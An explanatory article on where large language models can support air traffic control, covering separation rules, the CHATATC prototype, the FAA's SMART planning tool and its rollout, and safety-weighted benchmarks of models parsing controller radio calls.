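# Large language models in air traffic control: which tasks they can support and why general-purpose chatbots are unsuited to sequencing aircraft unsupervised

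## How controllers separate and sequence aircraft, and what a language model is

Air traffic control (ATC) instructs aircraft to keep them safely apart and moving in order. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and generate new text piece by piece. Much of a controller's work involves language: flight plans, written procedures, agreements with neighbouring units and, above all, radio calls. Researchers have therefore tried LLMs on most of this work, from planning traffic days ahead to talking to pilots and putting arrivals in order for a runway.

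These tasks differ in how much time people have to notice a mistake. They can have weeks to catch a flaw in next summer's traffic plan before it does any harm, but only seconds to catch a landing clearance for an occupied runway. Much of the case for using a language model in one part of ATC but not another depends on that difference, which is easiest to see by following one flight.

### From flight plan to landing

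Skyline 214 is an invented flight from Madrid to Amsterdam, flown by a 70-tonne twin-jet airliner. Airlines generally make their flights known months in advance, according to *Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming* (2026). They file the formal flight plan much later. The common rulebook is *Air Traffic Management* (2016, with amendments up to November 2024), a manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. It allows an operator to submit an ordinary flight plan no more than 120 hours before the aircraft is due to leave its stand. The plan gives the route as a string of named points and the airline's requested cruising level in hundreds of feet, so flight level 340 means roughly 34,000 feet.

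Flow managers act on this information first. Authorities divide the airspace into sectors, and each sector's controllers can handle only so many aircraft at once. ICAO wants each authority to declare this limit, usually in flights per hour. Traffic flow management keeps demand below the limit in three phases: strategic planning, typically two to six months ahead; pre-tactical planning, the day before; and tactical operations, on the day itself. In Europe the Network Manager at Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental agency, coordinates this work, and in the United States a command center of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does, as *Regulation Zero 2* (2026) describes.

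Managers use fairly blunt measures, such as rerouting a stream of traffic, opening another sector, or holding departures on the ground. In an American ground delay program, they specify the period and the flights, and an algorithm then rations departure slots according to the original schedule. If a bad forecast gives Skyline 214 a slot 25 minutes late, passengers may miss connections, but the aircraft is safe at its gate and there is still time to revise the plan. Even with a plan, an aircraft may still miss its planned entry time into a sector within the last 15 minutes. *Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* (2026) describes 15 minutes as an established timescale for tactical planning.

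Once the aircraft is ready to move, the tower takes over. According to *A Hybrid Tabu Scatter Search Algorithm for Simulation-Based Optimization* (2025), a ground controller at an American airport directs aircraft on the taxiways and a local controller is responsible for the runway. Madrid's arrangement is similar enough for present purposes. After take-off, the tower hands Skyline 214 to a unit that handles traffic around the airport, which then hands it to the en-route controllers.

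En-route controllers keep aircraft apart, put them in order and arrange handovers to the next sector. They work minutes ahead. In air traffic control, a conflict is a loss of separation that is predicted to happen if nobody acts. *AirTrafficGen* (2025), which describes a generator of simulated traffic, treats two aircraft as relevant to each other at a look-ahead of two to three minutes, comparable to the timescale of short-term conflict detection. Two airliners meeting head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles (NM) a minute, so for them that look-ahead means a distance of 30 to 45 NM. With a few minutes' warning, a controller can turn one aircraft, see whether the turn is working, and climb the other if it is not.

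As Skyline 214 descends towards Amsterdam, approach controllers merge it with arrivals from other directions into a single line. This is sequencing, which means deciding the order and times at which aircraft use a runway or pass a point. Controllers have fewer ways to correct a bad gap as an aircraft nears the runway. Under ICAO's procedures, they should ask for speed changes of no more than 20 knots on intermediate and final approach, and for none once the aircraft is within 4 NM of the runway threshold. At 140 knots, those last 4 NM take about 103 seconds. If the aircraft ahead is slow to leave the runway, the tower controller can tell the arriving crew to abandon the landing and go around, but this instruction is less effective the later it comes.

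### The separation minima

A separation minimum is the smallest distance or time that the rules allow between two aircraft, and a loss of separation occurs when they come closer than that. Where controllers can see traffic on radar or an equivalent system, ICAO's standard horizontal minimum is 5 NM. Below flight level 290, the vertical minimum is 1,000 feet. From there up it is 2,000 feet, except in designated airspace, where the 1,000-foot minimum applies up to flight level 410. Aircraft need only one kind of separation, so one may cross directly above another if 1,000 feet lie between them, and two may fly at the same level if they stay 5 NM apart. The head-on pair above would close a 5 NM gap in 20 seconds.

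Closer to an airport the radar picture is better and aircraft are slower, so an authority may reduce the horizontal minimum to 3 NM. It may reduce it further, to 2.5 NM, between aircraft following each other on final approach within 10 NM of the runway. One condition for this is that landing aircraft spend no more than 50 seconds on the runway on average, so that each has time to clear it before the next arrives. At 140 knots, an aircraft flies 2.5 NM in 64 seconds, which leaves a margin of about 14 seconds. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* gives much the same figures for the United States: 5 miles for most en-route traffic, 3 miles near airports within 40 miles of the radar antenna, and 2.5 NM on final approach with the same 50-second condition.

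Wake turbulence often demands more than the radar minimum. Every aircraft leaves rotating masses of air behind its wing tips, and those behind a large jet can roll a small one. ICAO sorts aircraft by maximum take-off mass into light (7 tonnes or less), medium (up to 136 tonnes) and heavy (136 tonnes or more), with a separate "super" category for listed types such as the Airbus A380. On approach and departure, the following distances apply when one aircraft flies directly behind another:

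| Aircraft ahead | Heavy behind | Medium behind | Light behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super | 5 NM | 7 NM | 8 NM |
| Heavy | 4 NM | 5 NM | 6 NM |
| Medium | radar minimum | radar minimum | 5 NM |

Authorities may instead use a finer scheme of seven groups, or convert the distances into times to allow for headwinds. In any version, the required gap depends on which aircraft lands first. Skyline 214, a medium, must stay 5 NM behind a heavy, or 129 seconds at 140 knots. If Skyline 214 lands first, the heavy can follow at 3 NM, or 77 seconds. These differences add up over a busy hour of mixed traffic, so choosing the order becomes an optimisation problem.

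### Maintaining separation and ensuring it

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic course that NATS, the main British provider of air traffic control, gives its trainees. Students learn to keep aircraft at least 5 NM or 1,000 feet apart, and to try to guarantee that they will stay apart even if the controller issues no further instructions. Carvell and colleagues call this "fail-safe".

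Suppose the crew of Skyline 214, at flight level 240, wants to climb to 340, and another airliner is about to cross its path at flight level 300. The controller could clear Skyline 214 all the way to 340, intending to turn it before the paths meet. The two aircraft are 6,000 feet apart at that moment, but keeping them separated depends on a second call. If the frequency is busy, the radio fails, or an emergency elsewhere in the sector distracts the controller, Skyline 214 will climb through the other aircraft's level. It is safer to clear Skyline 214 to flight level 290, then to 340 once the other airliner has passed. This burns a little more fuel, but the aircraft stay separated even if the controller never makes the second call.

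ICAO forbids controllers from clearing a manoeuvre that would bring two aircraft closer together than the applicable minimum. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (2025), a paper on assessing controllers in simulators, adds that controllers should allow for a possible loss of communication when issuing clearances, and that an exercise is not a success just because no aircraft collided. Allowing for lost communication is harder to do fully near the runway, since an aircraft on a heading towards the final approach needs another instruction to turn it into line. It is still a demanding standard for software, because a program that checks only the present distance between aircraft would approve both clearances in the example, although only one is good controlling. Warning systems on the ground and in the cockpit are there for when controlling has already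 gone wrong.

### Clearances and readbacks

A clearance is a controller's authorisation or instruction to an aircraft, such as a heading, a level or permission to land. The pilot repeats the safety-related parts, which is called the readback. For example, the controller says "Skyline two one four, climb to flight level two niner zero", and the pilot answers "Climb to flight level two niner zero, Skyline two one four." If the pilot says "three zero zero" instead, the controller must catch the error and reply "Negative, climb to flight level two niner zero."

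ICAO requires pilots always to read back certain items, including routes, levels, headings, speeds, altimeter settings, transponder codes and every clearance to enter, cross, land on or take off from a runway. The controller must listen to the readback and correct any discrepancy at once. The FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control* likewise makes the controller responsible for ensuring that the repeated items are correct. Controllers have little time to catch an error, because a jet climbing at 2,000 feet a minute can overshoot its correct level by 1,000 feet in half a minute.

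Controllers' wording is regulated as closely as their procedures. The ICAO manual, Doc 4444, prescribes phrases for clearances, instructions and acknowledgements. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) uses this prescribed wording as the basis for checking radio calls by computer. Standard phrases remove ambiguity and save effort under pressure. "Niner", for instance, is hard to confuse with "five" on a poor radio. A language model can easily imitate such a small, repetitive vocabulary, so its calls can sound entirely professional and still contain the wrong number.

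### How a language model produces text

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training adjusts the model's billions of numerical values until it assigns a high probability to the token that came next in its training text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. To generate text, the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A radio call takes perhaps a few dozen repetitions. Many current models also generate long intermediate reasoning before the answer, which helps with hard problems but takes extra time.

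Sampling is the step that picks the next token, usually with some element of chance. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, tested nine models as controllers, using a temperature of 0.8 and nucleus sampling at 0.95, both common settings. As an invented example, suppose the text so far ends with "climb to flight level" and the model gives "two" a probability of 90%, "three" 8% and "four" 2%. A temperature of 0.8 raises each probability to the power 1/0.8 and rescales the results to add up to one, which changes them to about 94.6%, 4.6% and 0.8%. Nucleus sampling then keeps the most likely tokens until their total reaches 95%, which leaves "two" and "three" and excludes "four". With these settings, the software picks "three" about once in 22 attempts.

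Setting the temperature to zero makes the software choose the most likely token every time. This makes the output much more repeatable, but repeatability does not help when the most likely token is wrong. Fluent output that is false or invented, such as a radio frequency that does not exist, is called a hallucination. The same calculation produces hallucinations and correct answers, and the two look alike on the page.

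The context is everything the model can draw on when it computes those probabilities, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents or data supplied. It has a maximum length, which Ghazanfari and colleagues set at 8,192 tokens for the models they ran on their own hardware, so that a conversation of 36 exchanges would not lose its beginning. Commercial models now accept far more. However large the context, an aircraft that nobody has entered into it has no influence on the output, even if that aircraft is close by.

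Developers can adapt a model to a task in several ways. The simplest is to put a worked example in the context, as Ghazanfari and colleagues did with a transcript of a different flight. This leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning alters the model's internal values by continuing its training on examples from one task, such as thousands of transcribed radio calls with the correct callsign and level marked. A fine-tuned model is usually more reliable on inputs that resemble those examples, but fine-tuning does not give it data on the current traffic, and its output is still probabilistic.

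Tool calling addresses a different weakness, arithmetic. The model writes a structured request for a calculation, such as the closest distance between two named aircraft over the next ten minutes. An ordinary program calculates the answer and adds it to the context, and the model continues from there. The arithmetic is then as good as the program and its data, but the model must still request the right calculation for the right aircraft and carry the result correctly into the instruction.

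### Chatbots and purpose-built systems

A general-purpose chatbot is an LLM product sold for any use. Nobody has designed it for a particular operational task, connected it to the data for that task or approved it for that use. A purpose-built system is software designed and tested for one defined task, whatever method it uses. Control rooms already have such systems. Carvell and colleagues describe tools that identify potential conflicts and predict flight paths but leave the choice of action to the controller.

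Some purpose-built systems rely on a solver, a program that searches for the best answer to a mathematically stated problem while respecting every stated constraint. A solver given a 3 NM separation minimum as a constraint will return a plan that keeps to it or no plan at all, whereas putting the same minimum in a chatbot's instructions only makes compliant output more likely. A solver's plan can still be wrong if the problem it was given omits an aircraft or uses the wrong wind. An LLM with live traffic data, a narrow set of permitted outputs and an independent check on each output can also be part of a purpose-built system, even if the same model runs a public chatbot.

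The table sets out the five tasks on which researchers have tried language models. Its last column assumes that nobody catches the error.

| Task | Time available to catch an error | Worst consequence of one error |
|---|---|---|
| Planning traffic flows | Hours to months | Widespread delay, or more aircraft in a sector than its controllers can safely handle |
| Understanding speech | Seconds, from the readback to the aircraft's response | A pilot acts on a wrong level or runway, leading to a collision |
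| Issuing instructions | Seconds | A clearance onto an occupied runway or through an occupied level, leading to a collision |
| Resolving conflicts | Minutes en route, less near an airport | A mid-air collision |
| Sequencing arrivals | Minutes while setting the order; about one to two minutes between landings | A collision on or near the runway, or loss of control in another aircraft's wake |

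## Planning traffic flows and other work away from the radio

Traffic flow management is the easiest part of air traffic control to introduce AI into, because people can review a bad suggestion before any aircraft acts on it. Suppose a forecast puts 46 flights into a sector that can handle 40 between 5 and 6 p.m., and a program suggests sending six of them by a longer route. A flow manager can check the suggestion against the weather forecast, call the neighbouring facility, and change or reject the plan while all six aircraft are still at the gate. If the manager wrongly accepts it, some passengers will probably arrive late, but controllers will still separate the aircraft in flight.

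Review has limits, though. If the program fails to detect that a sector will be overloaded, it makes no suggestion for anyone to review. A chatbot can also give a manager a fluent answer about past traffic with the wrong number in it. The manager can only catch that error by looking the number up, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save.

### CHATATC and past ground delay programs

An early language model for flow managers had this second problem. *CHATATC* (Abdulhak, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a research prototype that answers questions about past ground delay programs. These programs keep flights from circling above a destination that cannot take them. The manager who writes one has to choose an arrival rate, a start and end time, and which departure airports to include, and it can take years to learn to do this well. Max Li, who leads the project at the University of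 Michigan, told Keith Button of *Aerospace America* that managers wonder why they seem to be "starting from scratch" every time. The old programs are all on file, but nobody has time to filter decades of records during a shift.

The FAA adds an entry to a website each time managers propose, create, revise or cancel a ground delay program. Abdulhak and colleagues, who included a traffic management officer from the FAA's command center, collected 86,842 of these entries, covering 146 airports from February 2000 to November 2023. The text was far too long to fit in the context of GPT-4, the OpenAI model they used, so the team tried two ways to work around this limit.

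One approach was to paste the 13 wordiest entries straight into the model's context. When the researchers asked about Newark, the model described a program that managers had proposed in November 2022 because of wind. It gave the planned arrival rate (34 an hour, rising to 38), the maximum delay (105 minutes) and the average delay (44 minutes). The researchers checked the model's answers against the original entries by hand.

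The other was to fine-tune GPT-4, with a separate version for each of two airports, San Francisco and Newark. To save computing, each version learned from only 500 entries, again the longest ones. That is less than 1% of the 86,842 files in the collection, a detail that accounts of CHATATC tend to omit. Button, for example, writes that the team trained the model on all 86,842.

The San Francisco version was good at finding a program that matched a description, such as one from a particular date, one issued because of bad weather, or one with a given arrival rate. It also gave correct reasons for past programs. It did badly with questions about extremes. When asked which San Francisco program had the highest maximum delay, it named one from February 2009 with a delay of 784 minutes, but a manual search found a delay of 1,444 minutes. The wrong answer included a date and an advisory number,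 so a manager would have had no reason to doubt it.

This kind of question is difficult because finding the largest value requires comparing every record, and a model that generates a likely continuation does not necessarily do that. The record with the longest delay may not have been among the 500, since the team chose entries for their length. An ordinary database query would find the answer immediately, and a current model that could run one through tool calling would probably get it right. Managers may rarely ask about extremes, as Abdulhak and colleagues point out, but "how bad has this ever been?" seems a natural question before a major storm.

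Another failure appeared after the researchers added standing instructions for the model to answer in a bulleted list with set items, such as the date, times, arrival rate and runway configuration. The answers became more consistent, but CHATATC could no longer retrieve exact dates, even though they were in the records. This is a good reason to retest such a tool after every edit to its instructions. The paper gives examples of successes and failures but no overall accuracy figure, so it does not show how often a manager would have received a wrong answer.

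Abdulhak and colleagues wanted people to use CHATATC only for work that is not safety-critical, because the model can hallucinate, its accuracy is hard to measure, and nobody can see how it arrived at an answer. They also worried that managers would rely on it too much. They designed the home page to tell users that CHATATC is not a predictive tool, and they state that it cannot work out the best solution to a traffic problem. In a companion abstract, *ChatATC* (2024), Abdulhak, Govindjee and colleagues leave the final decision to the human operator.

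According to Button, the team has since built a phone app for CHATATC, which it plans to use in research with FAA traffic managers or airline operations managers that could begin in 2026. It has also started on a separate tool that generates training scenarios. Li would like CHATATC to eventually offer three or four ideas for a new program. Perhaps two would be useless, but the others would prompt something the manager had not considered. Michael McCormick, a former vice president in the FAA's Air Traffic Organization, reviewed the team's papers for Button and was not convinced. He thinks ground delay programs are already fairly easy to analyse and write, and he saw more promise in the training tool.

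### Scanning incident reports

The FAA has begun to use language models for work even further from live traffic. An agency spokesperson said in April that it was starting to scan incident reports and other data with large language models and machine learning, partly to find areas of risk at airports that both aeroplanes and helicopters use (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Delta’s CEO says AI’s biggest opportunity in aviation isn’t inside the plane*). An airliner and an Army helicopter collided near one such airport, Reagan National in Washington, in January 2025.

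The task suits a language model because people describe similar events in different words, so a search for a fixed phrase misses many of them, and no analyst can read every report. Analysts can discard any irrelevant reports the model selects. The relevant reports it misses are more of a concern, because nobody will look at them unless the FAA also checks a sample of what the model left out. The spokesperson called AI a valuable tool "but not a surrogate for human expertise". The FAA's interim policy, *N 1370.51 Generative AI Tools and Services*, covers the use of generative AI by all the agency's employees and contractors.

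### SMART, the FAA's planning tool

The FAA's biggest commitment to AI in flow management is a system for planning routes and schedules. On 22 June 2026 the agency awarded a 12-year, $875 million contract to Air Space Intelligence, a young company that already sold planning software to airlines. *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA's announcement, describes two connected products. Flow Management Data and Services will be the command center's new core technical system and will estimate present and future traffic from flight plans, airline schedules and live aircraft positions. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART) will add to it, using the same data to suggest changes before aircraft depart. The $875 million pays for both products, though news reports often attribute it to SMART alone.

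The main idea is to find congestion earlier. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told an industry conference in May that none of the agency's facilities could see the whole national airspace in one picture. Managers therefore tend to react to bottlenecks after they form. The FAA wants SMART to identify delays days, weeks or even months ahead, when there are more ways to avoid them. For example, an airline that learns in spring that its 8:00 departure will meet a crowded sector all summer can move the flight to 7:50, whereas on the day itself it can usually only leave later.

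According to the FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, SMART runs in the cloud as a planning layer alongside existing FAA systems and updates its forecasts and recommendations during the day. It is also meant to identify "potential conflicts", a confusing term here because it refers to mismatches between plans, such as airlines scheduling more flights than an airport can take, and not to aircraft predicted to come too close together. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated.

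SMART draws on about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. Staffing belongs on the list because a sector with too few controllers on shift cannot take its normal traffic, however clear the sky. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, sets out what happens to a recommendation:

1. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's data and decide which scheduling recommendations to forward.
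2. The command center in Warrenton, Virginia, receives these and sends them to the facilities that handle the airspace concerned.
3. Managers at each facility decide whether to carry them out.

A recommendation therefore goes through at least two groups who can stop it, and the last group knows the local airspace. Some accounts say controllers have the final say. Ryan says local management has it, and so does Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*. The difference matters when a controller thinks a reroute is a bad idea but their manager has already agreed to it.

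The FAA started using SMART on 21 September 2026, in limited operations for flights at the three main airports around Washington: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. It then added the en-route centers at Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). On 10 November the agency announced that it would use SMART in the airspace of all 22 US en-route centers.

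### Results so far

By the time of that announcement, the FAA said, SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is about 30 hours of flying and a little under 14,400 gallons in total. Over the 50 days from launch to announcement, SMART helped to reroute between three and four flights a day, while the FAA handles more than 45,000 a day nationwide. BigGo Finance values the fuel at roughly $62,000, which is tiny compared with the contract, although seven weeks of limited use is too little to judge a 12-year program fairly.

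The averages are also difficult to interpret. Nobody can observe how long a rerouted flight would have taken on its original route, so any saving depends on an estimate of that time. The figures cover only the flights that managers rerouted, and leave out the recommendations they turned down and any delay that a reroute caused to other aircraft by adding traffic to another sector. An independent evaluation would need data on all of these, and preferably a comparison with similar days on which managers planned without SMART.

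Air Space Intelligence built its earlier product, Flyways, with Alaska Airlines, which has used it since 2021. Flyways combines data on traffic, wind and weather, predicts how conditions will develop, and suggests routes to the airline's dispatchers, who make the decision. Alaska told Rose that Flyways saves it about a million gallons of fuel a year. Its dispatchers were sceptical at first but accepted it once they saw results. This is encouraging, but a dispatcher chooses routes for one airline, while the FAA has to balance the interests of all of them. A route that is ideal for one flight may be a poor choice if fifty others take it too. Rose reports doubts about whether the technology will scale up to this task.

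### What kind of AI SMART uses

The FAA's contract announcement and fact sheet don't specify what kind of model SMART uses, or whether it includes a language model. The fact sheet says only that the system works "using AI", and the announcement mentions "real-time predictive modeling" when describing the larger system. Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, is no more specific in the remarks Rose quotes, which describe users who had made decisions from static displays for years and now make them from a "predictive picture". In June, before the contract award, the magazine Flying described AI's role in SMART as improving predictions of aircraft trajectories.

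These descriptions suggest that SMART is forecasting software, probably combined with some method of searching for better routes and times. Many AI tools for flow management do not process language. MITRE, which runs a research center for the FAA, has tested a machine-learning tool that looks for early signs of gridlock on the ground at an airport and alerts traffic managers. SMART may well be closer to this than to a chatbot, though it could use a language model for a minor task such as summarising a forecast. Until the FAA or the company says whether it does, SMART's results are not evidence for or against language models.

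### Objections and the FAA's replies

Most of the criticism of SMART is about how the FAA has introduced it. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, says the agency did not consult it on the system's design, testing or implementation, BigGo Finance reports. Leaving controllers out could make the tool worse, because they know which reroutes look harmless on a map but are awkward to work in practice, and this knowledge may not appear in any of the 200 data streams.

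On 9 October, 25 members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the Washington rollout until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, staff training and oversight. They wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation and of the standards SMART would have to meet before the agency used it nationally. If the 90 days began at launch, they run until 20 December, and the FAA announced the national extension on day 50. Ryan and Pope note that the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. House Democrats have also asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the rollout.

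The FAA responds that people remain in charge. Its specialists validate the recommendations, facilities can refuse them, and the agency says the software cannot take control of an aircraft or replace controllers. In CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy answered "hell no" to the idea of AI managing the airspace in a controller's place. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, a sceptic, said a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries, according to Graham (2026) in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*.

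This is a good answer to the fear that software will start directing aircraft, but it doesn't address lawmakers' questions about how the FAA had tested the system and trained its staff. How well human review works depends on how well reviewers can recognise a bad recommendation, which requires training and knowledge of where the software tends to go wrong. The FAA could address much of the criticism by publishing its test results and the share of recommendations that specialists and facilities reject.

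The chief executives of Delta and American have supported SMART, though airlines had also warned that an abrupt transition could lead to unnecessary cancellations. On the day of the launch, Rose (2026) reported in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that other critics argue the system does not address larger problems. Staffing is an obvious candidate. In testimony that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, the union's president put the shortage during the 2025 government shutdown at 3,800 fully certified controllers. Better planning cannot reduce that shortage, though it can spread traffic more evenly among the controllers on duty.

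### The ground stop of 13 November

The FAA stopped departures nationwide three days after announcing the national extension of SMART. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, instability spread through 17 of the 22 en-route centers, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m. Given the timing, it is natural to ask whether the new software was responsible.

L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the FAA's communications network, said on 30 November that the cause was two incompatible types of network router (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The company had recently moved one telecommunications circuit from copper wire to optical fibre, which made the incompatibility worse, and the network then received more messages than it could handle. L3Harris has put temporary measures in place and has asked the router manufacturer for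 a software change.

This account does not involve SMART, and no link between SMART and the ground stop has emerged. However, the explanation comes from the contractor, L3Harris, which has an interest in the outcome. On 15 November the FAA said its joint inquiry with L3Harris was unfinished. An anonymous source with knowledge of the inquiry later told *The Washington Post* that investigators had not yet reached a final conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

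## Understanding radio instructions

Controllers give most of their instructions by voice, so radar data show where an aircraft is but not what its crew has just agreed to do. Software that turns radio calls into data could supply that information without transmitting anything itself. It could enter a newly assigned level on the controller's screen or warn that a pilot has read back the wrong one. These warnings have to be quick and mostly right, because a false one takes the controller's attention away from other aircraft.

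### From sound to data

Suppose a ground controller at Amsterdam tells our example flight, "Skyline two one four, taxi via alpha, hold short of runway two four." The software must first find where the call begins and ends. The radio's push-to-talk signal usually marks this, but some recordings lack it. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023), which draws on 5,000 hours of radio calls, describes detecting the end from the sound or the transcript instead.

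Speech recognition then turns the sound into words. The transcript is useful on its own because investigators can search it after an incident. The usual measure of its quality is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or added words divided by the number spoken. If a controller says "Skyline two one four, descend flight level one one zero" and the transcript has "one three zero", one word in ten is wrong and the rate is 10%. Dropping "good day" from a twelve-word call gives a higher rate, 17%, but is harmless, while the first error could put an aircraft at the wrong level.

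The software also has to identify the speaker. "Descend flight level one one zero" is an instruction if the controller says it, but probably a readback if a pilot does. The software can then pair each instruction with its reply, or measure how much of a shift a controller spends talking.

Classification sorts the call by type, such as taxi, hold, give way or change frequency. Supervisors could use counts of these types to estimate workload, and the type also determines which details the software should look for. In the Amsterdam call, these are the callsign, the taxiway, the runway and the limit, which is to stop before the runway. A program that extracts them could update the flight's electronic record, or sound an alarm if the aircraft rolls past its limit. If the program misses the limit, the record may wrongly show that the crew has permission to enter the runway.

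The last step is to compare these details with those in the pilot's readback. An LLM can do every step after speech recognition by working from the transcript. A speech LLM, which takes in audio directly, can do the recognition as well.

### Scoring mistakes by their consequences

Most tests of this kind of software count every mistake equally. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much the mistakes would matter. They used 1,000 calls, about 1.2 hours of speech, from three ground-control frequencies at Singapore's Changi Airport in March 2025. A licensed controller and a commercial pilot helped review the calls. The researchers then gave 11 models human-made transcripts of the calls and a list of categories to use, without worked examples or fine-tuning.

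Five licensed controllers from the tower at Beijing Capital Airport rated how much it would affect safety to miss or misunderstand each kind of item. Their average ratings became weights: 1.00 for a callsign, 0.95 for a runway or a condition, 0.90 for a taxiway, 0.65 for another vehicle, 0.30 for a frequency and 0.05 for a greeting. Each type of instruction has its own list of critical items, and the score for one call is

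score = r × (weight of critical items extracted correctly ÷ weight of all critical items)

The factor r is 1 if the model identifies the type of instruction correctly. Otherwise it is 0 for a high-risk instruction (hold, taxi or give way), 0.4 for a medium-risk one and 0.8 for a low-risk one.

In the invented order "Skyline two one four, give way to the A380 from your left", the critical items are the callsign and the other vehicle. If the model classifies the order correctly and extracts the callsign but misses the A380, it scores 1.00 ÷ (1.00 + 0.65), or 0.61. If it mistakes the order for a taxi instruction, it scores zero, even if it extracts both items correctly.

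A score of 0.61 seems high for a record of a give-way order that omits whom to give way to. Chang and colleagues therefore also calculated a strict score, which is zero for any call where the type or any critical item is wrong. The table gives the averages over all the calls. The first column of results is F1, a standard measure that combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of real items that the model finds. A perfect score is 1 in each of the first three columns.

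| Model | Items (F1) | Risk score | Strict score | Seconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 8.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 3.4 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 4.8 |
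| Qwen3-32B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 7.9 |

DeepSeek Chat and GPT-5.1 have risk scores of 0.40 and 0.68, although they look equally good in the first column. Even GPT-5.1, the best model on the strict score, got everything critical right in only about 42% of calls, despite having a human transcript to work from.

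The stronger models usually identified callsigns correctly, often more than 94% of the time. Runways were much harder, and Qwen-Plus and Qwen3-14B got fewer than one in five right. Only 68 of the 4,779 item labels were runways, so the exact runway percentages are uncertain. Accuracy on gates and on conditions, such as where to stop or whom to follow, also varied a lot between models.

These models are at least a generation behind those on sale in December 2026. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, gives some idea of the trend. It tested eight models on 500 calls from American and European airspace, and 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India rated the consequences of errors. On a similar strict score, GPT-5.1 reached 0.36 and the newer GPT-5.4 reached 0.44.

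The follow-up also replaced the simple weighted average with a weighted geometric mean, because the average lets several correct minor items make up for a serious mistake. In one example, a model changes "descend flight level 240" to 250. This output still gets 0.68 under the weighted average, but only 0.02 under the new score. Controllers' ratings of 200 outputs correlated more strongly with the new score (0.68) than with the weighted average (0.59) or ordinary F1 (0.44).

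### The collapse with speech recognition

A working system would not have human transcripts, so the Changi study ran the recordings through five speech recognisers (four versions of OpenAI's Whisper, and wav2vec2) and gave their output to GPT-4o mini. The model's risk score fell from 0.45 to between 0.04 and 0.07 with Whisper, and to 0.01 with wav2vec2. Its strict score was 0.00 with every recogniser.

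This result does not settle the question, because the combination tested was weak. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024 that scored only 0.16 on the strict score even with perfect transcripts, and nobody had adapted the general-purpose recognisers to controllers' speech. The researchers did not repeat the test with GPT-5.1 or Gemini. They also give no word error rates, so it is hard to tell how bad the transcripts were, or whether differences in format, such as "221" for "two two one", caused some of the failures.

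GPT-4o mini could still recognise the type of instruction about as well from Whisper's transcripts as from the human ones, but it lost the details. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) reports a similar result at an airport without a tower, where pilots announce their own intentions. A general recogniser made many word errors, but an LLM could usually still work out which aircraft a call came from and what the pilot meant to do. That may be enough to predict roughly where an aircraft is going, but a readback check depends on the exact numbers.

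### Systems trained on controllers' speech

Speech recognisers do much better after training on air traffic control speech. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Structured Command Extraction from Air Traffic Control Communications Using Large Language Models*, Mekerishvili (2025) compared two versions of Whisper on controllers' speech from a Dutch simulator. The general version had a word error rate of 34.8%, while an older version that other researchers had fine-tuned on controllers' speech had 14.6%. *ATCCaps* (2026) describes a new set of recordings and tests another fine-tuned Whisper, which still tended to fail on long callsigns and place names.

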